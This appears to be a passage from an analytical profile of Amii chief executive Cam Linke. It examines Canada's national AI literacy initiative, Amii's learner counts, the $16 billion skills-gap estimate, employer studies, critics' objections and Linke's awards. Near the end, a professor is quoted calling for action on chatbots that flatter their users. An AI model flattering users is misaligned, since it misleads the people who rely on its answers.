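Amii planned to launch the public course through community organisations on 4 December, and to open it to everyone after they had given feedback. Solomon suggested a faster rollout in November, saying that the course would take 90 minutes and reach "every single Canadian" in December, according to BetaKit's *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month* (2026).

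The Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) objected in October that the initiative "puts adoption before safety". The federation represents more than 370,000 educators, and Amii needs them to take the teachers' course. In *Canadian Teachers' Federation Calls for Stronger K-12 Protections in National AI Strategy* (2026), the federation had earlier welcomed parts of the federal strategy but asked for enforceable safeguards and consultation with teachers. Amii's courses cover bias, misinformation and privacy, but Amii can't provide the enforceable rules the federation wants, which are mostly for the provinces to make.

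### Counting learners

There don't seem to be any published enrolment figures since the September launch. The totals that Amii does publish need careful reading.

In April 2026 Amii said it had trained over 250,000 people worldwide. In May it said in a joint announcement with the university that its programmes had "impacted" more than 1.2 million learners, and in September Amii (2026) said it had "reached" 1.3 million. About a million more people are unlikely to have taken a course in the few weeks between April and May, and Amii still gave the number trained as 250,000 when it announced the university's subscription deal in May.

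Amii doesn't break down the 1.3 million, but it may be the sum of three of its other figures. In September the consortium's 61 members "represented" more than 900,000 students, and Amii had distributed over 184,000 school learning kits. With the 250,000 people trained, that makes about 1.33 million. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, about two thirds of the 1.3 million are students at a college or university that joined the consortium, whether or not they have opened the course.

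The same question applies to the target of one million students. Amii could come close to it just by signing up institutions, so a more useful measure is how many people finish the course and, ideally, what they can do afterwards that they couldn't do before. When an interviewer for BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026) asked what would count as being AI literate, Linke replied, "I'm not sure I have a specific metric", and offered "agency" as the aim. As with the goal for 2025, he has set an ambitious goal without saying how to check whether Amii has met it.

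### What was his to decide

When marking a provincial funding announcement in 2020, Linke wrote that Amii could do its work "thanks in large part" to money from Alberta, the province's innovation agency and CIFAR. He was being polite, but he was also right. The federal government had decided in 2017 to support an institute in Edmonton, and its 2021 budget set up a $60 million programme to pay Amii, Mila and Vector for helping organisations use AI. Because the money was for all three institutes, Linke can take only part of the credit for it.

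The university's scientific reputation is also mostly older than his tenure. Sutton had been in Canada for 16 years when Linke became chief executive, and his Turing Award recognised work that began long before. Amii added 12 researchers between 2018 and September 2020, but Shillington was in charge for about a year of that. Some of the applications Amii now promotes come from its professors' own projects. Martha White, one of Linke's co-authors, founded a company that uses reinforcement learning to help run water treatment plants. Amii may have helped, but she would have a strong claim to the credit whoever ran Amii.

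Linke's share of the credit is hardest to judge for Amii's industry work. Amii reported more than 100 partnerships about a year after ChatGPT appeared, when many companies wanted advice about AI. Linke didn't create that demand, but he had reworked Amii's services well before then, so Amii was ready for it. Partnership figures for Mila and Vector over the same years, counted in the same way, would show whether Amii grew unusually fast.

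Linke has a stronger claim to credit where Amii did something the other institutes did not, since they had the same federal backing and benefited from the same boom. One example is the hiring campaign. The money came largely from public sources and the university chose the professors, but Amii's leadership decided to put $30 million into permanent research capacity and to spend most of it outside computing science. The university hired 25 researchers as a result, although Amii's share of the national chairs doesn't seem to have risen since.

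The other is education. Solomon had said in the summer of 2026 that all three institutes would have roles in AI literacy, but in September the government put Amii in charge, and BetaKit's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative* reported that it was unclear whether Mila or Vector would take part. Solomon explained that Amii already had a course to build on. Linke inherited the start of this work, and Amii's training staff and their partners in schools and colleges wrote the material. But the school kits, the consortium and the subscription service date from his time, and a chief executive who cared only about research rankings could easily have left them out.

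## What does Linke argue about AI in public, and how has he been recognised?

Linke's case for AI literacy is part of a broader argument that Canada is good at AI research but slow to use the results. He and Joan Hertz, who chairs Amii's board, made that argument in a Globe and Mail article that Amii (2026) summarised in January. Canada trails the other G7 countries in adopting AI, and Linke and Hertz think this holds back its productivity. Linke said productivity and affordability would benefit if Canadians "use the best tools to produce goods and services". Amii's summary adds an estimate that AI could save each worker up to 125 hours of routine administration a year.

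The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Toronto think tank, agreed in April that adoption was low, at about 12 per cent of businesses, but was much more cautious about the gains. Technologies with many uses have often taken decades to raise productivity across an economy, and early adopters usually see modest gains while they experiment and pay for data, training and reorganisation. AI is improving unusually fast, so this history may be too pessimistic a guide. Rosalie Wyonch, an economist at the institute, said in *AI Is Starting to Trend in Canada. Why Isn't Productivity?* that "the gains will come from how businesses use it", a point that doesn't depend on the history. Linke would presumably agree, since much of Amii's work is teaching businesses how to use AI.

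### Customers for Canadian startups

Linke had made a more commercial version of the argument in a podcast interview at the 2025 Upper Bound conference, which BetaKit released on 2 June (*Amii CEO Cam Linke says Canada's AI strategy requires customers*, 2025). When the host asked about the next phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, Linke advised Canada to buy from its own startups, saying, "Nobody died from having too many customers."

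This is sensible advice from someone who ran a small software firm with no outside investors. A customer gives a young company money, as a grant does, but also a reason to fix the product and a name to mention to the next buyer. Canada already had plenty of programmes that paid for research, but they couldn't supply the customers Linke was talking about.

It doesn't fit perfectly with what he said seven months later, though. The best tool for a Canadian business is often not a Canadian one. Most organisations that use AI rely on ready-made products, and many of those presumably come from large American companies. A business could therefore follow his advice about the best tools and do nothing for Canadian startups. A government could deliberately buy from those startups, but that could mean accepting a worse product. Linke doesn't seem to have said how much worse would be acceptable.

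### What employers want from workers

On 21 May 2026 Amii released two studies about AI skills that it had commissioned. In Amii's *Closing the AI Literacy Divide* (2026), Linke said that AI "is not changing who organizations hire" but is changing what they expect workers to do. He took the sentence almost word for word from one of the studies, the Business + Higher Education Roundtable's *Understanding AI Workforce Skills Needs*. The roundtable brings together leaders of large companies and of colleges and universities.

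Its researchers interviewed 21 employers and reviewed what 49 organisations were doing with AI. Thirty-three of the 49 had at least 500 employees, although nearly all Canadian organisations are small or medium-sized. This is a reasonable way to learn how employers think about AI, but it can't show how common their views are.

The second half of Linke's claim has good support. Employers wanted people who could judge whether an AI system's output was right, and they valued critical thinking and communication more than specialised technical skills. The first half is too strong, because AI tools now do much of the routine work that many of these employers used to give beginners. They now expect new hires to start on harder tasks and help senior colleagues adopt the tools, so they will probably hire a different kind of beginner. One chief operating officer said that AI hadn't changed the type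 of person the company looked for, but the researchers wrote that hiring practices were shifting.

Amii also made the numbers sound a little better than they were. According to its release, 70 per cent of organisations using AI did not plan to cut staff and half were "actively focusing" on training the staff they had. The roundtable had reported that 70 per cent of users did not plan to change the size of their workforce. Its second figure was for businesses planning to adopt AI, not those already using it, and half of them intended to train current staff.

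### The patchwork

Linke also claimed that day that "a patchwork approach to AI education is no longer enough". The evidence for the patchwork comes from the second study, Signal49 Research's *Preparing an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026), which drew on interviews with 38 senior leaders at Canadian colleges and universities. The leaders said that whether students learned about AI depended mostly on keen individual lecturers. A few institutions had programmes for the whole campus, but many didn't know where to begin. The study also cites an international survey in which 24 per cent of Canadians said they had received any AI training, compared with 39 per cent of people worldwide.

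This is decent evidence that students' chances are uneven, but weaker evidence that a national programme would teach them better, because nobody compared what students learned under the two arrangements. Signal49 Research also acknowledged that the patchwork lets lecturers experiment in ways that a standard approach might prevent.

In the employers' study, most organisations relied less on formal courses than on experimenting, learning on the job and coaching from colleagues. A course could still teach people enough to start experimenting, and employers seem to provide too little training. In a survey of 2,501 adults for TD Bank, reported in HRD Canada's *AI skills gap in Canada widens*, only 37 per cent of workers said their employer had provided adequate training.

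### Agency without a metric

Linke's aim for the National AI Literacy Initiative is "agency". In an interview that BetaKit published two days after the launch in September 2026, he said this meant that teachers should be able to bring AI into their classrooms successfully, and that other Canadians should be able to deal with it at work and in their personal lives. He described the students' course as mostly about readiness for work and the public one as more civic. He said Amii would start from people's own goals rather than "charging in telling everybody what they need to do".

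His lack of a specific metric is understandable, because there is no agreed definition of AI literacy. The leaders in the Signal49 study variously took it to mean knowledge of how AI works, critical judgement, skill at writing prompts, and keeping up as the tools changed. But most of them also wanted a common standard, because without one their institutions couldn't set comparable goals or design courses that would work on a large scale. Linke had cited this research in May as proof that the patchwork had to end. The lack of a standard helps keep the patchwork going, so it is a bit awkward that the head of the national programme doesn't have one.

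A test of AI literacy could start from the federal strategy's definition, which *Reclaiming human intelligence in the Age of AI* (Iannitti, 2026) quotes and criticises. The strategy defines AI literacy as the understanding that lets people recognise AI, judge its outputs and "decide for themselves where it belongs in their lives". A test could cover the first two parts quite easily. For example, learners could judge twenty answers from an AI system, ten of which contain a serious error. Someone who trusts all the answers or none of them would get ten right. Only a person who can tell good answers from bad ones would do better, so a course that works should raise the score.

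The third part is harder, but it is closest to what Linke means by agency. A person who finishes the course and decides not to use AI for medical questions may have learned what the course was meant to teach. If Amii or the government counted only how many people used AI afterwards, they would see that person as a failure. BetaKit described the initiative as central to the government's plan to build public trust and "drive AI buy-in", so there is some risk that officials will count the wrong thing. A better measure would be whether people can give good reasons for their choices, including the choice not to use AI.

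Amii often talks about making people "AI-confident", but a course could make people more confident without making them more competent. In the TD survey, 32 per cent of respondents admitted to exaggerating their AI skills at work.

Because the public course is being rolled out in stages, Amii could evaluate it fairly by giving the same test to people at organisations that start early and at similar ones that start later. Repeating the test after a few months would show what they remember. This would cost very little compared with the programme.

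### The $16 billion claim

The economic case for training relies heavily on one number. When the University of Alberta began offering Amii's subscription in May 2026, its announcement, *Amii and U of A launch critical workforce-ready AI training platform*, said that a lack of AI skills contributed to Canada missing about $16 billion a year in economic gains. It credited a forthcoming study by Public First, a consultancy, which also estimated that skills shortages cut potential adoption by as much as 52 per cent. Amii's own announcement went slightly further, saying that the skills gap "represents" the $16 billion.

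Neither announcement says who commissioned the study or how Public First reached the figure, and the study doesn't seem to be public. Google commissioned an earlier Public First study, the *AI Opportunity Report* (2024), and Google's charitable arm funds Amii's work with colleges, but that doesn't show that Google paid for the new study.

The earlier report estimated that generative AI could add up to $230 billion to Canada's economy. If losing 52 per cent of potential adoption costs $16 billion, and gains rise in proportion to adoption, then full adoption would be worth $16 billion ÷ 0.52, or about $31 billion, less than a seventh of the earlier figure. The two studies may measure different things over different periods, but without the method we can't know which figure to give more weight.

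Estimates of this kind are usually upper limits. The Logic, a business news outlet, explained how the consulting firm Deloitte produced one for Scale AI, a federally backed industry group in Montreal. Deloitte assumed that 13 industries would deploy every generative AI tool available and added up the extra output. In health care and social assistance, it estimated that 38 per cent of 2.39 million workers could use AI and would become 4.7 to 8.4 per cent more productive, for a gain of $5.3 billion, or about $5,800 for each worker who could use it. Hospitals will not deploy every available tool, and some of the tools they deploy won't work.

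Even if the $16 billion figure is correct, it doesn't show how much of the loss a course could recover. The roundtable's study cites Statistics Canada data in which 85 per cent of organisations had no plans to use AI in the next year. More than three quarters of those, or about two thirds of all organisations, thought it was irrelevant to their business. Some of them are probably right, and training is mostly wasted on them. Others may not know what AI could do for them. Training is useful for this group, since the roundtable found that employers became more likely to adopt AI once they understood where it could help.

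Still, the case for cheap training holds even if the number is inaccurate. The national initiative's $13 million budget is less than 0.1 per cent of $16 billion. If Public First had overstated the loss tenfold, the courses would pay for themselves by recovering less than one per cent of the actual loss for a single year. Training that costs hundreds or thousands of dollars per place needs better evidence, because it leaves less room for error.

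### Objections to Amii's case

Amii earns money from the training it recommends. It sells subscriptions, and the federal government pays it to lead the national initiative. The university's announcement presented the subscription as an answer to a "$16B skills deficit". Amii also released the two studies through a programme that Google.org funds, and recommended that programme's own consortium. Google sells AI tools that trained workers might use.

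Linke doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly. In his defence, Amii is a non-profit, and the free national courses could take customers away from its subscription. The studies came from outside organisations and included findings that don't help Amii sell courses, such as employers' reliance on informal learning. The conflict of interest is a reason to check Amii's claims more carefully, but it doesn't make them false. It does weaken Linke's description of the federal mandate, in HRD Canada's *Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative*, as "a profound validation of Amii's proven track record". The government's decision shows that Amii had courses ready and that officials liked them, but not how much people learned.

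Critics of the national strategy, which came out in June 2026, had different complaints. Soon after its release, The Conversation's *Beyond literacy, students need to be fluent with AI* (2026) noted criticism that the strategy gave too little detail on safety and governance. *Think Twice*, a critical guide to AI from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, objected to the strategy's premise that Canadians need to trust in AI's promise. It argued that the government had assumed "largely without evidence" that AI would change society for the better.

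Linke welcomed the strategy in a statement that Amii published, where he spoke of Canada's "competitive edge" and said that "we can't afford to wait". He responded fairly to worries about falling behind, but he didn't answer the critics, who wanted to know what rules would apply while Canada hurried.

The government responded in part on 10 June by introducing Bill C-34, which would give companies that run AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. In INsauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada said the bill's effect would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, wanted further action on chatbots that flatter their users.

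A third objection concerns what literacy courses should teach. Iannitti is a vice-president at Actua, a charity that runs science and technology programmes for young people. She argues that critical thinking must be the primary goal, and worries that AI will do children's thinking for them. Her remedy includes hands-on activities away from screens, debate with other people, and what she calls "productive struggle", which means trying to work something out before looking up the answer. Actua works in a related field, so she isn't a neutral critic either.

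Iannitti and Linke both want agency, but Linke mostly means the ability to succeed with a technology that has already arrived, while Iannitti thinks agency depends on skills that people build without the technology. The federal courses partly address her concern, because Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says they will teach people to assess AI-generated information and to question AI where it doesn't serve them. But a 90-minute public course can only remind people to think critically. Schools have years to teach them how, so Amii's classroom learning kits are a better place to act on her advice.

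### Safety and regulation

Linke has said little in public about AI safety or regulation, and seems to have said nothing about extreme risks. His clearest remark was in April 2022, when he said it was crucial for governments to "make informed decisions that guide the development of the technology". He added that collaboration across disciplines and "open dialogue" were the only way to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Almost anyone in the field could agree with these remarks, whatever they thought about particular laws.

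Linke discussed regulation on the BetaKit podcast in 2025, including the failure of the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to become law. BetaKit lists the topic in its write-up but doesn't quote his view. Amii has an AI trust and safety team, but it was Stephanie Enders, another executive, who described its work in the January 2026 newspaper coverage.

### Recognition

Linke received his first award in 2011, when he was 28. Avenue, the Edmonton magazine now called Edify, put him on its Top 40 Under 40 list for "helping make Edmonton an entrepreneur-friendly city". Bautista, his co-founder at Startup Edmonton, had already been on the list. The award was partly for Linke's promise, since Flightpath had not yet secured its funding. He told the magazine that he didn't know whether the future would bring flying cars or a cure for cancer, but that entrepreneurs would make such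 things happen.

Linke made his 2022 remark about governments when he was appointed to the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. The government set up the council in 2019 to advise it on economic growth, research and keeping AI in line with Canadian values. The council could recommend policies, but the government made the decisions. One of the council's two working groups, on public awareness, had held online workshops to find out what Canadians thought of AI. The other, on commercialisation, had recommended a larger Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, more computing power and closer links between universities and industry.

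Amii's *Cam Linke Joins National AI Advisory Council* (2022) lists Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of Mila, and Elissa Strome, who ran the national strategy at CIFAR, among the other members. These members knew the subject well, but several led organisations that stood to gain from a larger strategy. The commercialisation report came out two years before Linke joined, so he wasn't responsible for it. It isn't clear what he contributed to the council or whether he still sits on it.

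The University of Alberta gave Linke its Alumni Horizon Award on 25 October 2023 for his professional achievements and contributions to the community. He called it "recognition of all of the teams and collaborators" he had worked with. The university was not a neutral judge, since Amii was paying for new research posts there, but it also knew his work well. The award covered his years with Startup Edmonton and at Amii.

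In 2025 Linke received an Impact Award from the Northern Alberta Business Hall of Fame. Its biography of him covers his startup work and his research on how AI systems can improve their own learning, but gives no specific reason for the award.
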